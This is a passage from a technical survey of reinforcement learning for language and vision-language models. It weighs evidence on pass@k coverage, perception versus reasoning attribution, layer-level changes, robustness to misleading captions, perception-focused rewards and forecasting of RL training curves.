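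Yue and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that the trained model's reasoning was already present in the starting model. On AIME 2024, one trained model solved 19 problems, all of which were among the 23 that its starting model solved. They also measured, on only two problems, how well the starting model predicted each token of the trained model's solutions, and found that these looked like solutions it was already likely to write. In contrast, SFT on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 raised the whole pass@k curve, presumably because the model was learning from a stronger one.

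In *ProRL* (2025), by contrast, Liu, Diao and colleagues reported that prolonged RL widened coverage, although pass@k fell in some cases. They suggested that earlier experiments had trained on a single field, such as mathematics, and stopped before the model had explored much. Longer training alone is not enough, since Yue and colleagues saw coverage fall with more steps. But they trained repeatedly on 2,000 mathematics problems, which is a poor test of what long training on varied tasks would do.

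### Right answers from wrong reasoning

Given enough attempts, a model can often reach the right answer by luck. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing in that range would get about 64% of the questions right at least once in 1,024 attempts.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, therefore count an attempt as successful only if both the reasoning and the answer are right. They call this measure CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for "chain of thought", the model's written reasoning. They had a small DeepSeek model judge each solution several times and checked some of its verdicts by hand. They used CoT-Pass@K to compare Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version trained by RL on mathematics.

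On ordinary pass@k, the starting model caught up with the trained model, as usual. By the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. Its advantage was much less clear on MATH-500 and AMC, where the starting model soon found sound solutions too, perhaps because it had seen the questions in pretraining. RL brought no improvement on Minerva.

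Wen and colleagues also explain why rewarding only the final answer should encourage sound reasoning. Suppose sound reasoning leads to the right answer 90% of the time and flawed reasoning 20% of the time, and 30% of rollouts reason soundly. The average score is then 0.41, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Under GRPO, sound rollouts get an average advantage of about +1.0 and flawed ones about −0.4. The argument fails when a flawed shortcut gives the right answer more often than sound reasoning does, and it covers only the training problems. It is compatible with what Yue and colleagues found, because a model can reason soundly more often without solving any new problems.

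Wen and colleagues are right that pass@1024 on AIME is a poor measure of reasoning, but guessing can't explain the whole dispute. Yue and colleagues removed the AIME 2024 problems that were easy to guess and checked the hardest of the rest by hand. They could judge six problems for each model, and found that the starting model had a sound solution to five and the trained model to four. They also saw the pass@k curves cross on programming problems, where a lucky guess almost never passes all the tests. The DeepSeek judge may also mark a starting model's terse solutions as incomplete, which would exaggerate the gain from RL.

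### Gains and losses in the same model

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* that the same training recipe widened coverage in some cases and narrowed it in others. They trained Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps, or about two passes through the data. A second Qwen run added 5,000 programming problems. For comparison, they trained both models by SFT on 40,000 solutions from a larger Qwen model. All tests used only text.

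They first looked at ordinary scores on other tasks. Of 14 benchmarks outside mathematics, Qwen improved on eight after RL on mathematics and got worse on six. Gemma had the same training data but improved on only four and got worse on ten. A selection shows how uneven the changes were:

| Score (%) | Qwen, start | Qwen, SFT | Qwen, RL | Gemma, start | Gemma, SFT | Gemma, RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
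| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 14.3 | 63.0 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 31.4 | 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 18.8 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 8.9 | 30.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 61.8 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 49.6 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (calling tools) | 30.9 | 4.1 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 9.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 22.0 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 23.9 | 68.1 |
| HaluEval (spotting false answers) | 35.8 | 0.0 | 29.1 | 61.2 | 0.0 | 60.2 |

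Some of the losses have little to do with knowledge. One ToolUse prompt was a request for five facts about axolotls. Qwen made the correct tool call both before and after RL, but after RL it went on to invent further turns of the conversation and repeat the call, so it failed. The SFT results are even more doubtful. HaluEval requires a "yes" or "no" answer, so a score of zero almost certainly means that the model no longer answered in that form. SFT probably caused more forgetting than RL here, but the difference is smaller than the table shows.

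The researchers then sampled 1,024 attempts at every question in six benchmarks. These are the results for RL on mathematics alone:

| Benchmark | Qwen pass@1 (%) | Qwen pass@1024 (%) | Gemma pass@1 (%) | Gemma pass@1024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 73.0 → 87.1 | 97.8 → 96.6 | 81.3 → 82.7 | 94.8 → 94.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7 → 33.5 | 90.0 → 83.3 | 24.4 → 27.8 | 80.0 → 76.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0 → 24.0 | 76.7 → 83.3 | 18.1 → 20.5 | 66.7 → 60.0 |
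| CodeContests | 19.7 → 25.8 | 63.1 → 63.7 | 23.3 → 21.2 | 55.7 → 54.9 |
| GPQA Diamond | 36.7 → 46.0 | 100.0 → 97.5 | 39.0 → 38.6 | 97.0 → 97.5 |
| BoxNet | 3.8 → 9.9 | 34.0 → 51.0 | 9.1 → 7.3 | 16.0 → 30.0 |

Coverage fell in five of the six mathematics comparisons, but by very few questions. Qwen went from 27 solved questions to 25 on AIME 2024 and from 23 to 25 on AIME 2025. Three of the four questions behind these changes had between one and three correct answers in 1,024 attempts, and an exact test gives p = 0.5 for each year. On GPQA Diamond, pass@1024 is almost uninformative because each question has only four options.

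The evidence for a gain is much stronger on BoxNet, a planning task in which the model must move coloured boxes to their targets. After RL, Gemma solved 14 new questions and lost none of the 16 it could already solve, which would be very unlikely by chance. On one of the new questions, it went from 0 correct plans in 1,024 attempts to 749. Its pass@1 still fell because it became less reliable on the 16 old questions. Solving more problems with a lower average success rate is the reverse of the ten-problem example.

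Some of the losses are also real. Before training on mathematics and programming, Qwen solved one CodeContests problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. After training, it never solved that problem because every program it wrote was too slow. Another problem went from no correct attempts to 74. Overall, Qwen stopped solving 22 problems and started solving 12 others, while its pass@1 rose from 19.7% to 31.6%.

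### Choosing between strategies

Cheng and colleagues attribute these results to changes in which strategy a model chooses. They had a language model describe and group the strategies in 16 solutions to each of 240 questions, before and after RL. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66, but 12.7% of the trained model's solutions used a strategy absent from the starting model's 16. These strategies need not be new, because a strategy that the starting model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples.

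Their mathematical model splits each solution into two steps, choosing a strategy and carrying it out. Training favours strategies that work on the training problems, and this preference carries over to new problems that look similar to the model. Let $\mathcal{S}$ be the strategies that training favours on a new problem, $\mathcal{M}$ the strategies that actually solve it, and $\pi_0$ the starting model's probabilities. In the limit of a very weak penalty for drifting from the starting model, the chance of choosing a working strategy after RL is

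$$\frac{\pi_0(\mathcal{S} \cap \mathcal{M})}{\pi_0(\mathcal{S})}$$

Suppose the starting model tries algebra on a problem 60% of the time, exhaustive search 39% and a geometric argument 1%, and only the geometric argument works. If the model always carries out that argument correctly, its pass@64 is 47%. If training eliminates algebra and keeps the ratio of search to geometry the same, the chance of choosing geometry rises to 1/40, or 2.5%, and pass@64 rises to 80%. If training eliminates geometry, pass@64 falls to zero. Coverage can therefore widen or narrow without the model learning a new strategy.

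A problem that the model solves in half its attempts counts as covered before and after training, and one that it solves once in a million attempts almost never counts. Changes in pass@1024 therefore come mostly from problems that it solves about once in a thousand attempts, where a small shift in the model's output probabilities can decide whether the problem counts. Those problems barely affect pass@1.

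SFT differs because it reinforces only the strategies in the example solutions, while RL keeps every strategy that earns a reward. This may be why Gemma lost more than Qwen when trained to imitate a Qwen model, whose strategies were probably closer to Qwen's own.

The account fits the results well, but it doesn't prove that RL teaches nothing new. The mathematical model starts with a fixed list of strategies, so it can't represent the invention of a new one. It shows that reweighting the existing strategies would be enough to produce the pattern.

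### Mazes the starting model never solved

The strongest evidence that RL can add an ability comes from a VLM. Shen, Zhi and colleagues (2025), in *Does RLVR Extend Reasoning Boundaries?*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on pictures of mazes, in a setup they call Ariadne. The model is given a picture of a maze and must write a list of moves (up, down, left or right) that exactly matches the correct path. The training mazes needed at most five moves and two turns, while the test mazes needed up to ten moves and four turns.

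The reward gave partial credit, so the model could learn from long mazes before it had ever finished one. Leaving aside a multiplier for turns, a perfect answer to a five-move maze earned 0.2 per move, or 1.0 in total. An answer that went wrong after three correct moves earned 0.1 per correct move, or 0.3 in total.

| Moves needed | Pass@1, start (%) | Pass@1, after RL (%) | Pass@1024, start (%) | Pass@1024, after RL (%) |
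|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.3 | 74.8 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.1 | 61.1 | 69 | 100 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 27.9 | 32 | 100 |
| 4 | 0.2 | 29.9 | 17 | 100 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 7.6 | 0 | 100 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0 | 41 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0 | 14 |
| 8 to 10 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0 | 0 |

Shen and colleagues conclude that RL created behaviour that the starting model did not have. The five-move result is hard to explain any other way, at least with the prompt they used. But the starting model solved none of the five-move mazes, while a program that typed five random moves would solve about 63% of them within 1,024 attempts, because there are only 1,024 possible sequences. This suggests that the model had a systematic fault, such as giving answers of the wrong length, as well as weak spatial reasoning. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt would show how much of the failure comes from such a fault.

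Guessing also weakens the evidence from longer mazes. A program that guessed at random, but knew the path's length and never doubled back, would solve about 65% of the six-move mazes within 1,024 attempts, compared with 41% for the trained model. Pass@1 is better evidence, since the trained model's 0.5% is about five times what that program would get.

The researchers also tested the model on real maps, which it had not trained on. MapBench scores a route by its length, with 1.0 for the shortest possible. The average score improved on all nine kinds of map, from 2.29 to 1.47 on trail maps but only from 1.93 to 1.91 on city maps. A model trained by SFT on the same mazes improved on six kinds, and by less. On ReasonMap, which uses transit maps, accuracy on long questions rose from 6.0% to 7.5%, while the average answer doubled in length. Some skill seems to transfer, but average scores don't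 show that the model can now solve a wider range of real maps.

### Medical images and Muse Spark

Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues (2026), in *When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?*, reached a conclusion much closer to that of Yue and colleagues. They asked the models to classify small medical images from twelve datasets by choosing from given options. They first compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with two existing medical models, OctoMed (trained by SFT) and QoQ-Med (trained by RL).

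| Accuracy in one attempt (%) | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | OctoMed (SFT) | QoQ-Med (RL) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia in chest X-rays | 50.5 | 86.0 | 62.4 |
| Blood cells | 13.2 | 76.0 | 14.0 |
| Retinal scans | 32.6 | 82.8 | 28.7 |
| Abdominal organs | 14.4 | 18.7 | 10.9 |

OctoMed also had higher pass@16, while QoQ-Med often had lower pass@16 than the starting model. This is weak evidence about SFT and RL in general, because different developers trained the two models on different data.

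The researchers' own RL runs are more informative. They ran RL from both Qwen2.5-VL-7B and OctoMed, training on one task for each of three types of image. RL raised accuracy on the training task, and often on other views of the same organs. On a different type of image, accuracy hardly changed, and pass@16 sometimes fell, especially without the medical SFT. Jeddi and colleagues conclude that SFT widens what the model can do and RL then makes it more reliable.

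The accuracy results support this, but pass@16 is a poor measure here. The pneumonia task has two options and the retinal task four, so random guessing would give a pass@16 of almost 100% on both. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's 50.5% accuracy on pneumonia is about what random guessing would give. A fall in pass@16 may only mean that the model now guesses consistently instead of at random.

It still seems sensible to measure pass@k on a small validation set, then use SFT if the result is low and RL if it is high. Following this advice, the researchers trained OctoMed by RL on 8,000 medical questions, and its average over six benchmarks rose from 62.2% to 64.9%. Before choosing between SFT and RL, an evaluator should subtract the score expected from guessing at the same $k$.

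Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports the one relevant result from a large commercial model. Pass@1 and pass@16 both rose steadily during RL on Muse Spark, which takes images as well as text. Meta takes this as a sign that RL made the model more reliable without reducing the variety of its reasoning. However, the pass@16 curve covers the training data, and Meta shows only accuracy for held-out tasks.

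### Which results fit together

Meta's result is compatible with the finding that RL narrows coverage, because 16 attempts are usually too few to show the narrowing. On AIME 2024, the Qwen model that Cheng and colleagues trained scored higher than its starting model at 16 attempts (67.2% compared with 51.4%) but lower at 1,024 (83.3% compared with 90.0%).

The result also depends on how much room the model has to improve. A model that already covers 97.8% of MATH-500 can gain at most 2.2 points but can easily lose some, while one that covers 34% of BoxNet has much more to gain than to lose. Yue and colleagues mostly tested mathematics and programming, which are well represented in pretraining data. Shen and colleagues chose mazes because the starting model was so bad at them.

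The form of the reward probably explains much of what remains. Partial credit for mazes, unlike an all-or-nothing reward, let the model learn from problems it never solved, as in the film-quotation experiment by Clay and colleagues. The maze training also included short paths that the starting model could already solve, so the model may have learned single moves from these and then combined them. Repeating the experiment with the same mazes and an all-or-nothing reward would separate the two explanations.

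The disagreement over long training is harder to settle. Results from Cheng and colleagues give only mixed support to ProRL's explanation that the training tasks must be varied. Adding programming problems raised Qwen's coverage on BoxNet from 51% to 67% and on AIME 2025 from 83% to 90%, but lowered it on CodeContests, the programming benchmark, from 64% to 60%. Nobody has yet shown which mixtures of training tasks reliably widen coverage.

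No pass@k test can prove that an ability is completely new. A model that fails 1,024 times in a row may still have a success rate of up to about 0.29%, at 95% confidence. For most purposes this doesn't matter, since few people will pay for thousands of attempts at one problem, but it does when a whole result depends on a few such problems, as it does on AIME. The evaluator should then take the problems that only one of the two models solved, sample new attempts from both models, and read the reasoning behind any success.

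## Finding out whether the model sees better or reasons better

To answer a question about an image, a VLM has to pick out the right information (perception) and then draw the right conclusion from it (reasoning). A benchmark score combines the two. Suppose a model reads 60% of the figures correctly, reasons correctly about half of those, and fails otherwise, for a score of 30%. RL could raise the score to 42% either by getting the model to reason correctly about 70% of the figures it reads correctly, or by increasing the share it reads correctly from 60% to 84%. Testing without images can't distinguish these two outcomes, because the model needs the image in both.

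Researchers who separate the two abilities mostly find that RL improves reasoning more reliably than perception. *On Asymmetric Optimization of Reasoning and Perception in Vision-Language Model Post-Training* (2026) reports this for both SFT and RL, based on controlled experiments. It attributes the RL result to "reward coupling", meaning that a single score for the final answer covers both steps, so GRPO penalizes a misread figure and a reasoning mistake in the same way. The explanation is plausible, but several of the experiments on this question are noisier than their conclusions suggest.

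### Which errors better information would correct

Yang and colleagues developed a method called Perception and Reasoning Attribution (PARA), which helps a model with one ability at a time and counts how many of its errors disappear. It has three steps:

1. Run the target model on a benchmark and keep the questions it gets wrong.
2. Have a stronger model describe each image in detail without seeing the question. Give the description to the target model and ask the question again, once with the description alone and once with the image as well. The errors corrected either way form the set $P$.
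3. Have the target model write its own description, also without seeing the question, and let the stronger model answer from it. The errors corrected this way form the set $R$, but an error counts only if the stronger model can also answer correctly from the image itself.

The researchers used two stronger models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Luna, and counted an error as corrected if it was corrected with either. With $n$ errors in total, the two kinds of headroom are

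$$\text{perceptual headroom} = \frac{|P|}{n}, \qquad \text{reasoning headroom} = \frac{|R|}{n}$$

At the measured rates, better descriptions correct 15 of every 100 errors that Qwen3-VL-4B makes on MathVista, so perceptual headroom is 0.15. A better reasoner corrects 6, so reasoning headroom is 0.06. Three errors are in both sets, so the two kinds of help correct 18 in total and leave 82 uncorrected. The paper's "reasoning bottleneck index" is the share of correctable errors that a better reasoner corrects, here 6/18, or 0.33.

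The same model gives very different results on other benchmarks. The last two columns are calculated from the published ratios, so they are approximate.

| Per 100 errors by Qwen3-VL-4B | Corrected by better descriptions | Corrected by a better reasoner | Corrected by either | Corrected by neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK | 54 | 24 | 63 | 37 |
| PerceptionBench | 42 | 13 | 48 | 52 |
| MMMU | 46 | 57 | 71 | 29 |
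| MATH-Vision | 32 | 30 | 42 | 58 |
| MathVista | 15 | 6 | 18 | 82 |

Yang and colleagues tested four models on 17 benchmarks. On MathVista, which many people treat as a reasoning test, better descriptions corrected more errors than better reasoning did in all four models. Most of the correctable errors are therefore perceptual, but 74–82% of the errors were not corrected by either kind of help. Strict marking may explain some of these. The researchers required an exact match with the stored answer, and many MathVista answers are numbers or words that a model could write in more than one way. Neither kind of help would fix a correct answer that was rejected only because of its form.

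The balance between perceptual and reasoning headroom also depends on the model. On MME, a broad test of perception and simple reasoning, two Qwen models had more reasoning headroom, Llama 4 Scout had about the same amount of each, and Gemma 3 27B had much more perceptual headroom (0.79 compared with 0.51). An evaluator therefore has to measure headroom for each model and can't rely on the benchmark's reputation.

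### What the method can miss

PARA has more chances to attribute an error to perception than to reasoning. With two stronger models and two ways of presenting each description, the perception test gives the target model four attempts to correct an error, while the reasoning test allows only two. On four-option questions, independent random guesses would correct 68% of errors in four attempts and 44% in two, and the extra check on the stronger model would lower the second figure. The model's real attempts are not independent guesses, so the bias is probably smaller. Asking each question again with an uninformative description would show how many errors the model corrects just by trying again.

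Another difficulty is that a written description can omit visual details. It might list every line in a graph but not say which of two curves is steeper at a certain point. If the target model saw that detail but didn't write it down, the stronger model can't use it, and the estimate of reasoning headroom will be too low. The estimate can also be too high, because the stronger model may fill gaps in a poor description from its general knowledge.

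To check how much information the descriptions lose, Yang and colleagues had each model answer from its own description instead of the image. Average accuracy fell by only 0.1 to 3.4 points, depending on the model, and the two sets of scores correlated closely across benchmarks (R² = 0.97). The small drop is reassuring. The high R² is less so, because the benchmarks range from very hard to very easy, and even a crude substitute for the image would rank them similarly. Some questions also don't need the image, so a model can answer them even if its description is poor, and these questions are common in benchmarks such as MMMU.

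The samples are also small. The researchers used 200 questions per benchmark, so a strong model leaves few errors to study. Gemma's ScienceQA results are based on only 13 errors, so a single question changes the headroom by almost 8 points.

### Whether RL gains follow the headroom

Yang and colleagues then trained Qwen3-VL-2B and Qwen3-VL-4B by RL on about 47,000 visual questions and tested them on seven of the benchmarks. They report that percentage gains over the starting score were smaller on benchmarks with more perceptual headroom and larger on those with a higher reasoning bottleneck index. These relationships had the same direction for both model sizes and both RL algorithms. They conclude that current RL makes better use of reasoning headroom than perceptual headroom.

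This trend depends heavily on one benchmark. With ordinary GRPO, the correlation between perceptual headroom and relative gain is −0.65 for the smaller model and −0.47 for the larger one. Without MATH-Vision, both correlations are close to zero (0.01 and 0.08). MATH-Vision had the lowest perceptual headroom of the seven benchmarks and by far the largest relative gains, partly because the smaller model started at 13.5%, so a rise of 4.6 points is a 34% relative gain. The correlation between the reasoning bottleneck index and relative gain is 0.42 for the smaller model and 0.01 for the larger. Yang and colleagues describe these as broad trends, not as predictions for individual tasks.

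Headroom is also hard to compare before and after training, because it is a share of the errors that remain. Suppose a model makes 100 errors, and better descriptions would correct 40 of them. If RL removes 20 of the other errors and leaves perception unchanged, perceptual headroom rises from 0.40 to 0.50, as though perception had become worse. Dividing the number of correctable errors by the total number of questions avoids this problem, because that total stays the same.

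### Looking for the change inside the model

Researchers can examine which of a language model's layers RL changes. In *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?*, Li, Li and Zhou (2026) studied three published series of VLMs trained with SFT and then RL. They first replaced the usual benchmark score with three narrower ones. "Vision" counts questions the model answers correctly with the image but wrongly with a black picture. "Vision-to-reasoning alignment" counts questions it answers correctly both from the image and from a written description of it. "Reasoning" is accuracy on text-only mathematics.

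| Score before → after RL (%) | Vision | Alignment | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMMReasoner | 47 → 42 | 55 → 61 | 78 → 78 |
| MMR1 | 44 → 50 | 46 → 54 | 60 → 62 |
| Revisual | 40 → 35 | 56 → 59 | 81 → 88 |

Average benchmark accuracy and alignment rose in all three series, while the vision score fell in two. However, a model that gets better at guessing answers from the text loses points on the vision score even if it sees as well as before. Every score is also a whole percentage, which suggests that each test had about 100 questions and that the scores have a standard error of up to 5 points.

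The researchers then divided the layers into early, middle and late thirds. Swapping visual information between nearly identical images affected answers mostly when done in the early and middle layers, while text-only mathematics depended more on the late ones. To locate the effect of RL, they built hybrid models with some thirds from the RL model and the rest from the SFT model. The table gives the change from the SFT model in points, with the series in the same order as above.

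| Thirds taken from the RL model | Change in alignment | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Middle and late | +4, +5, +3 | +3, +1, +4 |
| Early and middle | +8, +4, +2 | 0, +4, +3 |
| Early and late | 0, +13, −5 | −5, +12, +7 |
| Early only | +2, +10, 0 | −5, +19, +4 |
| Middle only | +3, +6, +4 | +2, −4, +5 |
| Late only | +3, +4, +2 | −5, +4, +3 |

Only the hybrids with middle and late layers from the RL model improved on both measures in every series, and Li and colleagues conclude that the useful changes are in those layers. But alignment changed by about 3 to 5 points on average for all six combinations. Transferring only the early layers raised MMR1's reasoning score by 19 points to 79%, while the full RL model scored 62%. It's hard to see how part of the RL update could improve reasoning so much more than the whole update, so this result mostly shows how noisy the measurements are.

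A second experiment froze one third of the layers during RL to see whether the gain disappeared. Full RL raised alignment from 21% to 29% and reasoning from 26% to 34%. With the late layers frozen, the model still reached 27% on alignment and 34% on reasoning, keeping most of the improvement. The average score on MathVista, MATH-Vision and MathVerse was 34.0% before full RL and 33.3% after, so there was no overall benchmark gain for freezing to remove. These results do not establish the paper's claim that changes to the late layers are necessary.

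The evidence about attention, which determines how strongly each token draws on the others, is more consistent. In all three series, tokens in the model's written reasoning attended more to visual tokens after RL, mainly in the later layers.

### How agents use what they see

Zhang and colleagues found a similar shift in the small game-playing agent whose success rates rose sharply after RL. To see where its better answers about the game scenes came from, they trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict facts about a scene, such as the number of holes in the ice, from the model's internal activity. If a probe becomes more accurate during RL, the fact has become easier to extract from the part of the model that the probe reads.

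| Probe accuracy (%) | Vision encoder, range during RL | Middle language layer, start → peak |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, number of holes | 65.6–68.9 | 80.6 → 93.3 |
| Sokoban, number of boxes | 20.7–23.6 | 47.9 → 63.6 |

The encoder results stayed almost flat while the language layers improved, which the paper's title describes as learning where to attend but not how to perceive. Before RL, a probe on the middle layer got the number of holes right 81% of the time, but the model answered only 29% of such questions correctly. The model already had much of the information but wasn't using it.

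The encoder's output may have changed even though the probe's accuracy on it stayed flat. The language layers receive the image only through the encoder, yet the probe was more accurate on the middle layer than on the encoder. The encoder's output must therefore contain information that this kind of probe misses, and the probe could miss changes in that information too. The researchers also cite earlier work in which a form of RL based on preferences gave a VLM stronger visual representations than SFT did.

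The change in attention was small. Before RL, each image token received on average 0.340 times as much attention as the average token, and after RL it received 0.358 times as much. To test whether more attention to the image can improve answers, Zhang and colleagues increased it artificially in the untrained model, without changing any parameters:

| Questions about | Before (%) | With more attention to the image (%) | Extra correct answers |
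|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 28.9 | 33.9 | 9 of 180 |
| EzPoints | 82.2 | 83.3 | 2 of 180 |
| Sokoban | 25.0 | 27.9 | 4 of 140 |
| Navigation | 78.8 | 80.5 | 14 of 800 |

The last column is calculated from the percentages. Most of these gains could individually be due to chance, but the same change also helped three other models in all nine tests. More attention to the image therefore seems to explain part of the improvement. The researchers did not test whether it helps the agent win games, which also requires planning.

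### Misleading captions and false reasoning

If RL taught models to rely on the image, misleading text should have little effect on them. *On Robustness and Chain-of-Thought consistency of RL-Finetuned VLMs* (Zhao, Shah and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five open models, all trained with RL from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The questions covered simple skills such as counting and judging where objects are. In one test, the researchers put a false caption before the question, such as one that placed a cat on the wrong side of a sofa. In another, they wrote the first lines of the model's reasoning and included the false claim there.

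Both changes lowered accuracy substantially. In two of the models, Vision-R1 and VLAA-Thinker, false reasoning reduced the probability of the correct option almost to zero. True captions raised accuracy, and the caption "This is an image." barely changed the results, so extra text alone did not cause the drop. Commercial models from OpenAI and Google lost less accuracy, but the comparison is inexact for false reasoning because the researchers could only ask those models to begin with it, not insert it directly.

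These tests show that the models depend heavily on text after RL, but they don't show that RL caused the dependence. When Zhao and colleagues ran RL themselves from the same starting model, accuracy improved under misleading prompts as well as normal ones. The five published models, however, beat Qwen2.5-VL-7B in only 8 of 25 comparisons on these spatial benchmarks with normal prompts, so their RL had done little for basic visual skills.

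The written reasoning also became less reliable during RL. The share of responses in which it supported the final answer generally fell, even as accuracy rose. In one example, a model reasoned that a room had one curtain and then chose "2", the correct answer. Such a response could easily mislead anyone who reads the reasoning to decide whether the model misread the image or made a logical mistake.

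Training on a mixture of true and false captions made the model much more resistant to false captions, but helped less with false reasoning. Rewarding consistency between reasoning and answer worked on its own, but when combined with the mixed captions, it led the model to follow whatever helpful hints it was given. Results also varied widely between random seeds, sometimes more than between training datasets, so a single run is weak evidence in this area.

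### Combining skills across text and images

Another way to separate perception from reasoning is to give a model the same problem in words and as a picture. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one that swapped layers, did this with two synthetic tasks in *Unveiling the Compositional Ability Gap in Vision-Language Reasoning Model*. In one task, the model has to find the total area of several shapes with labelled sides. In the other, it has to find which shape on a grid is nearest to a given one. They trained the 3-billion and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-VL on 4,000 examples of each task.

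Reasoning learned from text transferred poorly to pictures. After SFT on the text versions, the larger model solved 99.8% of the grid problems presented as text but only 4.2% of those presented as pictures. RL on text did slightly better. It reached 5.2% on the grid pictures and 28.0% on the area pictures, compared with the untrained model's 20.8% on the latter. Mistral, by contrast, found that RL on text raised visual scores by several points. The results probably differ because the benchmarks Mistral used depend largely on knowledge and reasoning, while these grid problems are easy once the model has located the shapes.

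The researchers then tested the models on finding the total area of a given shape and its nearest neighbour, a task that combines two skills the models had practised only separately.

| Accuracy on the combined task (%) | Text, 3B | Text, 7B | Pictures, 3B | Pictures, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.4 | 46.4 | 5.8 | 13.0 |
| After SFT | 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 7.2 |
| After RL | 93.0 | 81.2 | 17.4 | 31.2 |
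| After RL with descriptions and partial credit | not run | not run | 28.6 | 52.8 |

RL did far better than SFT, but it did much worse on pictures than on text. After ordinary RL on pictures, the 7B model solved 74.6% of the area problems and 83.2% of the grid problems. If it could use one skill after the other, with independent errors, it would solve about 62% of the combined problems, twice its actual score. Some of the shortfall may be perceptual, because the combined pictures contain both a grid and labelled sides, which the model had not seen together.

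In the last row of the table, the model had to describe the picture before reasoning and earned partial credit for correct intermediate values. Together, these changes raised the 7B model's score to 52.8%. Partial credit alone raised it to 39.6%, while descriptions alone lowered it slightly, to 28.0%. The program that drew the pictures supplied the correct values, but real photographs and charts rarely come with them, which limits how widely developers can use this method.

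### Rewarding perception directly

Other researchers have tried to improve perception without a full set of correct intermediate values. Min, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models*, trained a checker called Perceval to find statements in a response that contradict the image. During RL, the tokens in those statements get a lower advantage than the rest of the rollout:

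$$A'_{i,t} = A_i - \alpha\, m_{i,t}\, |A_i|$$

Here $m_{i,t}$ is 1 if token $t$ belongs to a false statement and 0 otherwise, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. With $\alpha$ = 0.1, the advantage for tokens in a false statement falls from +1 to +0.9 in a successful rollout and from −1 to −1.1 in a failed one. The penalty has to be small. At $\alpha$ = 0.3, the 3B model did worse than with ordinary GRPO on three of four benchmarks, perhaps because the checker marks whole phrases, including words that are not wrong.

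Yang and colleagues supervise attention instead, in a method called GRAD. In each group of rollouts, they take the one with the highest reward and train the less successful ones to distribute their attention over the image in the same way. This needs no checker, but it assumes that the most successful rollout looked in the right place, and a lucky guess would break that assumption. They compared GRAD with three earlier methods:

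| Method | What it adds to GRPO | Gain over GRPO, smaller model (points) | Gain over GRPO, larger model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRAD | Copies attention from the best rollout | +2.9 | +2.5 |
| Vision-SR1 | Rewards perception separately | +1.4 | +1.2 |
| VPPO | Concentrates updates on tokens that depend on the image | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| OPAD | Reinforces the attention patterns of successful rollouts | −0.4 | +0.3 |
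| Perceval | Penalizes false statements about the image | +1.7 | +1.1 |

The first four rows are averages over seven benchmarks for models with 2 and 4 billion parameters. The last row is an average over eight benchmarks, some of them different, for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, so it isn't directly comparable. The gains are small but mostly positive. They may be somewhat overstated, because Yang and colleagues used a single random seed, and Min and colleagues compared settings of $\alpha$ on benchmarks they also used for their main results.

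On the smaller model, GRAD beat GRPO on both perception and mathematics tests, by 3.1 points on PerceptionBench and 3.0 on MATH-Vision. Better perception could explain both gains, since a mathematics problem with a diagram also requires reading the diagram, but so could a general improvement in training. Yang and colleagues therefore measured headroom again after training the larger model. GRAD reduced perceptual headroom on five of the seven benchmarks and GRPO on two, which supports better perception as the explanation.

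The choice of training tasks may matter more than these additions. Min and colleagues trained mainly on visual search, which means finding small objects in large pictures. Ordinary GRPO raised the 7B model's score on V\*, a visual search test, from 62.3% to 84.3%, and Perceval added only 2.1 points, or 4 of the 191 questions. The size of the GRPO gain is uncertain, because Zhao and colleagues measured 78.5% for the same starting model, which would make the gain about 6 points instead of 22. Yang and colleagues trained on a mixture of mathematics, commonsense and general visual questions, which may have given RL less opportunity to improve perception. Researchers could find out whether the bias towards reasoning comes from RL itself or from its usual training tasks by training one copy of a model on visual search and another on mathematics with diagrams, with the same algorithm and compute,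 and then running PARA on both.

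## Forecasting the rest of a training run from its early part

The comparisons so far require a finished model, but a developer partway through an RL run wants to know how much higher the score will go if the run continues. The usual method is to fit a curve to the scores so far and extend it. This works well on stable text-only mathematics runs whose scores have already begun to level off. It works much worse early in a run, on benchmarks unlike the training tasks, and on the noisy reward logs that most projects keep. There is almost no published evidence on whether it works for vision-language models and agents.

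### A curve that levels off

Khatri and colleagues describe the score during RL with a saturating curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the RL compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, and $R(C)$ is the model's average success rate on held-out problems. The curve has four parameters:

- $R_0$ is the score of the starting checkpoint.
- $A$ is the asymptote, the score that the curve approaches as compute grows without limit.
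- $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain.
- $B$ sets how steep the curve is. Going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes $81^{1/B}$ times as much compute, which is 81 times for $B$ = 1 and 9 times for $B$ = 2.

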